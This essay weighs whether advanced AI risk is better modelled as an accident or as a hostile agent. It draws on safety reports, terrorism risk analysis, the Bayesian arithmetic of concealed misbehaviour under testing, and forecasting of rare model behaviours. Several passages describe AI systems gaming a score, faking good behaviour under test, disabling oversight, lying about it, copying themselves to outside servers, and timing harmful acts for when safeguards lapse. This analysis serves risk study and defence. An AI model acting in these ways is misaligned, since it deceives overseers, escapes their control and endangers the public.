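# Is the danger from advanced AI more like an accident or more like a hostile agent?

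## What are the two models of the danger?

People who study the risks of advanced AI reason about them in two ways. Some compare AI with aircraft, reactors or chemical plants, which mostly work and do damage in the few cases where something goes wrong. Others compare it with a rival that may come to pursue aims opposed to people's and may be better than people at achieving its aims. The choice of comparison affects how large the risk looks and which precautions make sense.

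An explosion at an industrial plant illustrates the comparison between advanced AI and ordinary technology. *Accident Investigation Using Process Control Event Diagrams*, a study in process safety, describes a dryer whose standby mode was dangerous. The control system automatically moved the dryer into a more hazardous state. The operators' display showed that something was abnormal but not that a fire or explosion was imminent. Three maintenance workers were looking for the cause when the dryer exploded and injured them. Plants all over the world run automated equipment every day without such an outcome. The controller would have taken the same step if the workers had been a mile away, and it did not hinder the engineers who later traced the fault.

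The other model compares advanced AI to a hostile agent. Suppose a company trains an AI system to raise its score on some measure of performance, and the system comes to pursue the score by any means, including cheating. The developers notice and plan to retrain it. The system predicts that retraining would end its pursuit of the score, so it behaves well during tests while copying itself to outside servers. It is a better programmer than anyone who looks for the copies, and it tries to plan around each new precaution.

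Parts of that story have already happened in laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, describes models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. One model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Based on evidence up to December 2025, the review judged that models which tried such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

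In the **accident model**, AI does harm in the small share of cases where something goes wrong, and the system does not choose those cases in order to defeat its safeguards. In the **hostile-agent model**, harm comes from a capable AI that chooses its actions to further goals opposed to human interests.

Engineers have used the accident model for decades, recording which parts fail and designing systems to allow for those failures. ARIA (2015), a French government synthesis on industrial automation, reports that the hardware of automated systems accounted for 8% of the failures recorded at ten international oil groups' facilities between 1981 and 2009, though this share does not show how often the hardware fails. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson points out that most techniques in the field treat software, people and organisations as though they failed at random and independently, because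 otherwise the mathematics becomes unworkable. She thinks this is much too simple, since major losses often involve a poor safety culture and bad decisions. Her criticism still fits the accident model, because even when negligent managers undo every protection in a plant, nothing in the plant is searching for gaps to exploit.

### Agents, goals and misalignment

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. The dryer's controller followed its programmed logic and was not an agent in this sense. The AI industry uses the word more loosely, for products that carry out complex tasks, use software tools and act with little or no human oversight. Many of these products are probably agents in the strict sense too, though the label alone doesn't show that they are.

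A *goal* is the result towards which an agent selects its actions. A *capability* is a task that a system can perform and how well it performs it in given conditions. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the difference between these ideas. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still capable of finding its way around, but it had learned to pursue the spot rather than the coin.

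That agent was misaligned and harmless. Misalignment becomes a danger on the scale of the hostile-agent model only in company with other things, and Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present before people lost control of an AI:

- capabilities great enough to undermine human control
- a propensity to use them that way
- a deployment that gives the system the access and the opportunity

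A customer-service chatbot with odd goals and no access to anything important fails at least one of these conditions.

Neither model depends on AI systems having an inner life, though words such as "want" and "pursue" can suggest one. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether AI systems are conscious.

### Three senses of "hostile"

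An AI could be hostile out of malice, with people's suffering or death as its goal. It could also be hostile without malice, harming people only if they stood in the way of some other goal. Or it could be indifferent and harm people as a side effect of what it was doing, like a company that drains a marsh without considering the frogs.

Most authors who use the hostile-agent model have in mind an agent that does harm without malice, as in the burglar and marsh examples. Jason Crawford's *Four lenses on AI risks*, published by The Roots of Progress, says that a far more intelligent species might, at worst, exploit people like livestock, exterminate them like pests, or drive them extinct through neglect. Farmers do not hate cattle, people kill pests because they are in the way, and extinction by neglect requires no attitude towards the victims. The misaligned systems that Bengio and colleagues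 describe might likewise lie, hide what they have done or resist being shut down so that they can keep pursuing some other goal.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were likely not acting out of "spontaneous malice", according to the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. That may well be right, but the agents could still have been willing to do damage in pursuit of another goal.

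Indifference lies closest to the accident model, and the border runs through what the system predicts. If its choices take no account of the harm, because it has no expectation of it, the case resembles the dryer. If it expects the harm and goes ahead, it is willing to harm people in pursuit of a goal, which is what "hostile" means here. Nor is indifference likely to stay passive in a capable agent. People who are being harmed try to stop the work, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to get them out of the way. The frogs never applied for an injunction. (Whether a capable AI would acquire such goals at all is a separate argument.)

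### Crawford's scale

Crawford offers four comparisons for AI, and in order they make a scale from one model to the other.

He starts with the simplest form of the accident model, which treats AI as software. All software has bugs, especially when the code is complex and poorly understood, and some are found only once the software is in use. AI is an extreme case because developers train it rather than design it line by line.

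He next considers AI as a complex system. His example is the financial system, which can look stable and then collapse quickly with little warning. The accident model is harder to apply to such a system because past performance is a weaker guide and many things can go wrong together. But a bank run still differs from an attack, because nobody plans it to get around the regulator's defences.

The other model treats AI as an agent whose interests differ from its owner's. Crawford compares this to what economists call the *principal–agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your ends and not their own. An employee can chase a bonus at the company's expense, and a demagogue can claim to represent the people while seeking power. Crawford writes that however much agents are trained to obey rules, some will learn only "don't get caught". A precaution that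 works against a bug may therefore teach an agent what to hide. Human societies cope with such behaviour through laws, reputation and limits on power. Crawford advises, at a minimum, giving AI no more power or freedom than a human would get, and no less scrutiny.

At the far end of the range, AI resembles a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species, and humans are in the position of the societies that expanding Western empires overran. He calls this an extreme version of the principal–agent problem, in which the agent is far stronger than the principal. Courts and reputation do little to restrain an agent that can ignore them.

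The largest step is the middle one, from complex system to employee, and it separates the two models. At that step, the thing that causes harm begins to take account of the people trying to prevent it. The step from software to complex system makes failures harder to predict, and the step from employee to empire shifts the balance of power. Crawford's undated essay is out of date on one point. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems, then chatbots and image generators, were not yet autonomous agents with goal-directed behaviour. Bengio and colleagues list several commercial AI agents already in use, so his third comparison, the employee, no longer concerns only the future.

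Both comparisons can also apply to the same system, because an accident can produce an agent. For example, an ordinary software bug in the scoring of a training exercise may produce an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal.

### Why the word "accident" confuses the debate

Writers on AI often call a disaster that nobody intended an "accident" and one that somebody intended "misuse". The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized this pairing in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable). He argued that "accident" makes the outcome sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built the technology, when the risk was obvious and they failed to take it seriously. He also argued that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but most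 people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. He attributes most of the danger to structural risk, which is harm that arises from how technology changes incentives and institutions.

Several readers thought Krueger had the word "accident" wrong. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Industrial usage supports Shah. After an explosion at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia in August 2008, the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board told Congress that "significant lapses" in safety management had likely helped to cause "this accident", according to ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August, 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion*. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the start-up, with its unchecked computer controls and bypassed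 safety interlocks, was called "unacceptable". Everyday usage gives Krueger more support. Another reader, Olivier Coutu, noted that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, was puzzled by the word too, but his reply was more useful on the distinction behind it. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks) kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that or did not. He reported that newcomers keep assuming he means that they did, even after he has told them many times that he means the opposite. Discussions of AI risk therefore need a term for a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

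Krueger answered that the line is less firm than it looks, because intentions don't specify everything. Byrnes had himself given an example that is hard to classify, in which two countries each tell an AI to help win a war, and together the two systems kill everybody. Neither country wanted that outcome, but each AI was doing the sort of thing its owners had asked for. The two men eventually agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide the field, though Byrnes still thought the distinction between what designers intended and what they never wanted was "pretty solid".

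On that narrower point Byrnes has the better case, since a distinction with hard cases at its edge can still sort most of what people worry about. But it is a distinction about the designers, and it leaves open what the machine was doing. Rob Bensinger's contribution to the same thread brings this out. He imagined someone who builds an AI in order to become dictator and fails to align it, and he filed the result under accidents, because the builder's wishes no longer make any difference. The AI in his example could be as hostile as any in the literature. What the developer or user intended is one question, and what the system pursues is another:

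| | The system does not select its actions for results that involve the harm | The system selects harmful actions to reach its goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intended the harm** | A dryer explodes; a chatbot invents a legal precedent | An AI deceives its developers to keep a goal they never meant it to have |
| **Somebody intended the harm** | A swindler sends out letters that a chatbot wrote | An attacker orders an AI agent to break into a network, and it plans the break-in |

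The accident model describes the top left of the table. The hostile-agent model mainly describes the top right, where the catastrophe is unintended but the agent is still hostile.

Keeping the questions apart also matters for remedies, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a bad user too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

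### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both "reliability challenges", such as fabricated facts and flawed computer code, and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Because this definition depends on human intention, it covers both an AI that invents a legal precedent and one that outwits its makers.

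They do distinguish the two within the heading. *Active* loss of control, they write, would require systems much more capable than those of 2025, and the systems would have to use those capabilities in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. They treat *passive* loss of control, where people hand over so many decisions that their control wears away, partly under systemic risks. They also allow that somebody might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, which by their own definition would not be a malfunction, so the categories don't fit every case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has separate headings for mistakes and misalignment, alongside misuse and structural risks, and that division is closer to the difference between the two models.

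Official use of the term "loss of control" is also changing. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported on AI agents and the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Hindustan Times, the panel uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February review had found no current system capable of causing a loss of control. The two statements differ partly because there is new evidence and partly because the panel sets a lower bar, since its definition can include a system that people eventually manage to stop.

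## How does a risk estimate change when the source of harm can choose its moment?

If advanced AI fails the way machinery does, estimating the danger takes three numbers: how many times people use the system, how often a use goes wrong, and how much each failure costs. Their product is the *expected harm*, the average loss if the same situation occurred many times. Take a system with a million uses a year, a failure in one use out of 10,000, and a loss of $5,000 per failure. It fails about 100 times a year, and those failures cost about $500,000 in total. An insurer could set a premium from that figure.

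The failure rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to get, because developers want it before release, when they may not have seen any failures.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers run a system 1,000 times and it never fails. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be small and the testers lucky. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* clean runs, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*.

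*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons in particular, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has tried a new technique on 30 patients without a complication can rule out only complication rates above roughly 10%. For software used a million times, an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate still allows 3,000 failures, and lowering that limit to one would take about three million clean tests.

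The 3,000 is a ceiling and should not be used as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that adopting such limits out of caution can lead to errors when they are used in later predictions or decisions. They prefer to start from a *prior*, a probability assigned before the test that reflects everything already known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticizes these limits, because their pessimism compounds when analysts combine several of them.

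According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule also requires independent trials and a constant chance of failure. Trials of copies that share a flaw are not independent. The chance of failure also isn't constant if a system behaves differently when it is being tested, and in that case the 0.3% limit applies only to the tests.

### When the system may be concealing something

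*Concealment* here means behaving well under test in order to act differently later. Why an AI might do this is a separate argument, but the effect on the arithmetic is easy to work out. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of concealment after a run of clean tests:

P(conceals | clean) = P(conceals) × P(clean | conceals) ÷ P(clean)

The last term, P(clean), is the total probability of a clean record, counting both concealing and honest systems. Suppose the developers start with a 1% probability that their system conceals, and that a concealing system never slips up. For simplicity, suppose also that an honest system passes every test. A clean record is then certain in both cases, so the probability of concealment given a clean record is 0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1), or 1%. It stays at 1% however many more clean tests the developers run.

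Now let a concealing system have a 0.1% chance of giving itself away in each test:

1. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368.
2. The chance that the system conceals and also has a clean record is 0.01 × 0.368, or 0.00368.
3. The chance that it is honest and has a clean record is 0.99.
4. The probability of concealment given a clean record is 0.00368 ÷ (0.00368 + 0.99), or about 0.37%.

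A thousand tests have reduced the suspicion by a factor of less than three. It would take about 9,200 clean tests to reduce it to one in a million. The result depends heavily on how often a concealing system slips up:

| Behaviour of a concealing system | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability of concealment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It never slips up | 100% | 1% |
| Even chance that it never slips up or does so in 0.2% of tests | 57% | 0.57% |
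| It slips up in 0.1% of tests | 37% | 0.37% |
| It slips up in 1% of tests | 0.004% | 0.00004% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because developers are unlikely to know whether their tests can catch a concealing system at all. The average slip rate there is 0.1%, as in the row below, but no number of clean tests can bring the probability under about 0.5%, because this kind of test may never work.

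A clean record can even count against a system. Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of being a concealer, and that an honest system makes ordinary mistakes in 0.1% of tests. An honest system then has only a 37% chance of a perfect score over 1,000 tests, while one that conceals flawlessly always gets one. A perfect score therefore raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 2.7%.

Expected harm also has to be calculated differently. Harm from accidents rises in proportion to the number of uses, but a concealing system might need only one use to do its damage. Suppose it waits for a good opportunity, has a 50% chance of success, and does $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. With the 0.37% probability from above, the expected harm is $18.5 million, compared with $500,000 a year from the ordinary failures at the start of this section. But someone who started with a prior of one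 in a million instead of 1% would get at most $5,000, and could reasonably spend the safety budget on ordinary failures. People who disagree about the prior can therefore run the same tests, get the same clean results and still disagree.

### Copies that fail together

Large, sudden losses can happen without concealment. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day whether or not the copies fail independently, but correlation changes how the failures are spread over time.

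If the copies are independent, the company will see no failures on about 37% of days, one failure on another 37%, and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 fail together is 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the copies are fully correlated, nothing happens on 99.9% of days, and on the remaining 0.1% all 1,000 fail at once. A faulty update, or an unusual input that reaches every copy on the same morning, could cause this without any hostility.

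Correlation between failures matters most when damage grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital that loses one infusion pump can borrow another from the next ward, but not if every pump has stopped. If damage rose with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage would be about two units with independent copies and 1,000 units with fully correlated ones, even though the average number of failures is the same.

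Correlation also weakens the evidence from testing. A thousand runs of one model version under the same conditions may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. If all the runs must pass or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as a single run.

Either a shared flaw or a hostile agent could make many AI systems fail at once, so seeing this happen isn't enough to tell an observer which model of the danger applies. The two differ in timing. A shared flaw causes failures whenever its trigger occurs, even if every safeguard is working, while a hostile agent would prefer to act when safeguards aren't working.

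### The argument over terrorism

Risk analysts have debated whether methods designed for accidents can estimate the risk from an opponent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method engineers first developed for nuclear reactor accidents. One common version has the same form as the accident calculation and multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the loss if it succeeds).

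In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox wrote that the formula, among other faults, makes no adjustment for correlation between its terms. For example, if a warehouse has no guard one night in ten and a burglary succeeds only on those nights, a thief who makes an attempt one night in ten, at random, succeeds on 1% of nights. A thief who makes just as many attempts but tries only when the guard is away succeeds on 10% of nights. The second thief steals ten times as often, although the number of attempts and the warehouse's average vulnerability are the same in both cases.

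In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) turn the thief's watching into a rule of attacking only on a day when the chance of success is at least some threshold. A patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and is more likely to succeed when it attacks. The vulnerability term then depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. If a capable AI followed such a rule, a long period without attacks would be poor evidence of safety, because a patient system and a harmless one would both produce it.

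The department's own work soon drew the same criticism. Its first bioterrorism assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 pathogens, 27 natural and one engineered. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that dozens of experts gave probabilities for each step of an attack, such as choosing a target and choosing and acquiring a pathogen, just as they might for an earthquake or a reactor failure. The model then multiplied these probabilities along every branch of a tree of possible events. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review the department had requested, the National Research Council identified mathematical and statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and more basic problems with how the assessment treated terrorist behaviour.

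Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the review committee, use the September 2001 attacks as an example. Experts would have assigned a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the use of aircraft. Multiplying these together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. The example proves less than it seems to, because any particular plot is improbable beforehand, and a low estimate for one plot is not a mistake if the analysts also add up all the others. The committee's stronger point is that the experts' probabilities stood in for the terrorists' decisions. If the government stockpiles a treatment for anthrax, a terrorist can switch to something else, but a fixed probability of an anthrax attack doesn't change. The committee proposed models that start from the attackers' objectives and calculate which actions would best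 serve those objectives.

Ezell and colleagues defend the older approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). In the passages Brown and Cox quote, they call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems.

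Brown and Cox replied with small invented cases. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, skips the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they are too difficult, and carries out the third. The ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose a target, whereas a seismologist's forecast has no effect on where an earthquake strikes.

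Another of their cases shows that secrecy is no cure. An attacker can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Everyone agrees on the odds, so B looks like the attacker's choice and the place to spend the money. But suppose that the attacker can investigate first and find out whether B will work. If it won't, the attacker turns to A. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

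| | Attacker cannot investigate | Attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect heavily against B** | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| **Protect lightly against both** | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes only because of a difference in what the attacker can learn before acting. Nobody's intentions have changed, and the defender's estimates were accurate. An AI that can find out whether anyone is monitoring it would belong in the right-hand column.

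Past records can mislead for a similar reason. In a third invented case, attacks of type B are about twice as likely to work as attacks of type A, for both elite and ordinary attackers. But elite attackers have carried out nearly all the A attacks, so overall A has succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%. The attackers know this. A defender who relies on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards B.

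Ezell and colleagues have a fair case on the logic of probability. The concealment calculation earlier in this section is itself a probability conditional on what the developers know, and it works well enough for a deceptive system once someone includes the deception in it. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees and game trees can represent an attacker's reasoning. They object to assigning a number to the attacker's behaviour and stopping there, and their examples are convincing on that point. The examples are too simple to show how often real assessments go wrong, but they refute the claim that nothing fundamental changes.

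When an attacker's information is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the worst probability that fits the known facts. Developers might start with a 1% estimate that a system is concealing something, and know only that such a system would slip up in between 0% and 0.1% of tests. After 1,000 clean results, their estimate would be between 0.37% and 1%, and on this advice they would plan for 1%.

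### Where to put the defences

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, asked how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. They found that it is best to concentrate the money where it has the greatest effect if the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion.

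A small example using the formulas in Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, shows the size of the difference. Three sites would suffer damage of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million if struck. Each unit of protection reduces the damage at one site by $1 million, and the defender has six units.

If the threat is a storm that will strike exactly one of three sites, with chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, each unit of defense does the most good at the second site, so all six should go there. If the threat is an attacker, the defender should keep reducing the largest possible loss until the units run out. The first site then gets five units and the second gets one, so that an attack on either would cause a loss of 5. The third site gets none because it would lose only 4 even undefended, which makes it the least attractive target.

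| Units at each site | Average damage from the storm | Worst damage an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 (best against the storm) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5, 1, 0 (best against the attacker) | 4.7 | 5 |
| 3, 1.8, 1.2 (in proportion to possible damage) | 4.3 | 7 |

The plan that works best against the storm leaves the most valuable site unprotected, and an attacker could do twice as much damage as under the plan designed for an attacker. But if only the storm comes, average damage is almost 50% higher under the attacker plan than under the storm plan. A government that faces both threats has to balance these two risks, which is the problem that Zhuang and Bier (2007) set out to model for terrorism and natural disasters. They noted that the usual "all-hazards" approach, which favours protections that work against every kind of emergency, does not explicitly account for how terrorists will respond.

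### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

AI developers can usually learn more from testing than how often a model passes or fails. A language model's response varies between attempts, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure or estimate this probability even when every response they have collected so far is harmless.

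The method uses the most dangerous queries in the test set to estimate how the danger grows as the number of queries increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one query in *n*. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values of a distribution tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) approaches a straight line when plotted against log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

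Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of eliciting harmful behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 elicits the behavior about 3% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 attempts would have good reason to expect some after release.

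Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model. The average error across those combinations was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a factor of 1,000 or more, though the probabilities involved were small. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled the whole distribution of queries instead of its extreme end.

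They also tested behaviour closer to the hostile-agent model. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer had the model gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Then they varied the standing instructions that gave the model a job and a personality, to see which would lead it to choose that answer. Forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had yet made the bad answer more likely than the other. As the paper acknowledges, answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

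For ordinary failures, this method improves on the rule of three because it can give a warning even when no failures have been recorded. It could also catch a model that is bad at concealing harmful behavior, because testers who sample each query many times have many more chances to see a slip, provided that the slips are independent.

But the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that human adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A concealing model would break the assumption from the other side. Even if testers copied real users' requests word for word, any clue that separated test from deployment could change the response, and the line would then extrapolate only the model's behaviour under test. (How well current models recognise tests is a question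 for experiments.)

Jones and colleagues suggest running the same forecasts on live traffic, where differences between testing and deployment matter less. That should work well for a fault that gradually becomes more frequent, since the highest elicitation probabilities would rise before the first serious failure. But a system that is waiting for the right moment could cause harm without any near misses first.

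## Why expect AI failures to remain ordinary accidents?

An AI that waits for a chance to attack is dangerous only if people build one and then give it something worth attacking. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think that ordinary engineering and caution will probably prevent this. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, a technology that will transform society over decades and that people can keep under control. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

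### From capability to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so the fair comparison for an advanced AI system is a person who also has AI to help.

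On this account, a loss of control takes two steps. Growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power then leads to the loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they hope alignment will give very powerful systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably grow without limit, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already have methods for this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, or installing a circuit breaker that halts it when some measurement passes a threshold. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise draws lessons for AI from decades of safety engineering for software-controlled machinery.

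The comparison with an AI-assisted person assumes that the assistant is trustworthy. Someone with such an assistant may well be a match for any AI system, but he can't count on its help if the assistant is itself the system in question. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by proposing that simpler, more reliable systems oversee the more capable ones. Whether a simpler system can do this when the gap in capability is large is an open question.

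They then argue that an AI has to perform reliably in less important work long before anyone gives it the power to make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with that flaw would never gain the power to run a factory or the world.

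Organisations seem slow to trust new methods where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

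They tell this story to explain why adoption is slow. But the tool had passed its tests, and hospitals were already using it when the flaw was discovered. If tests can miss a simple data error, they could also miss a system that behaves well in order to win a bigger role, because its clean record would prove very little, as the arithmetic of concealment showed.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Among firms developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most conservative and came to lead the field. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax, had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. They are probably right about Cruise, but four firms are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had been aggressive and was still in business, though facing lawsuits.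 They also concede that the market doesn't always punish poor safety. Social media companies neglected safety and prospered. And a company might be so large that a single failure would devastate much of society, and its later bankruptcy wouldn't undo the harm.

A system might only pretend to be reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, which a bank can't do with a dishonest employee, and advances in AI improve both deception and its detection. If tests miss the deception, other protections remain, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure.

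These advantages are real, but nobody knows yet how large they are. They do not resolve Crawford's worry that training will teach some agents only to avoid getting caught.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They define a speculative risk as one where people don't know whether the true risk is zero, but further research could tell them. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty was about the asteroid's course, and more measurements resolved it. If an analyst gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, which more measurements can't resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid because the argument for it rests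 on assumptions about AI systems that research can check.

A speculative risk in this sense can still be large. Before the extra measurements came in, a 2% chance of an impact deserved as much preparation as a 2% chance of anything equally destructive. The definition is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't give a value for the prior probability that the previous section's estimates depended on.

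### How driving became safer

The long record of driving becoming safer supports the optimism. According to official US statistics, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in the early 1920s. By the mid-1960s the figure was between five and six, and through the 2010s it was a little over one. But a technology can kill more people even as each use becomes safer. Driving became about 20 times safer per mile, yet total deaths rose from roughly 13,000 a year to 36,000 in 2019 because Americans were driving some 60 times as far.

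The improvement in car safety took a century, and at first carmakers did not think safety was their job. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Firms competed by cutting corners on safety as long as other people bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the firms bear them.

Regulators could do this because transport failures are easy to see and can usually be traced. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and if the brakes were at fault, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes, so companies face much less pressure to fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

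Carmakers also had many chances to learn. Each crash killed a few people, everyone else kept driving, and the next model could include a better seat belt or steering column. The cause of a crash didn't change in response to what engineers did about it. Most failures of today's AI systems are similar. If a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge will soon point out the error, and the developer can work on the next version. But the history of car safety offers little guidance on a failure so large that nobody gets a second try, or on one whose source adapts to each fix.

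### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built.

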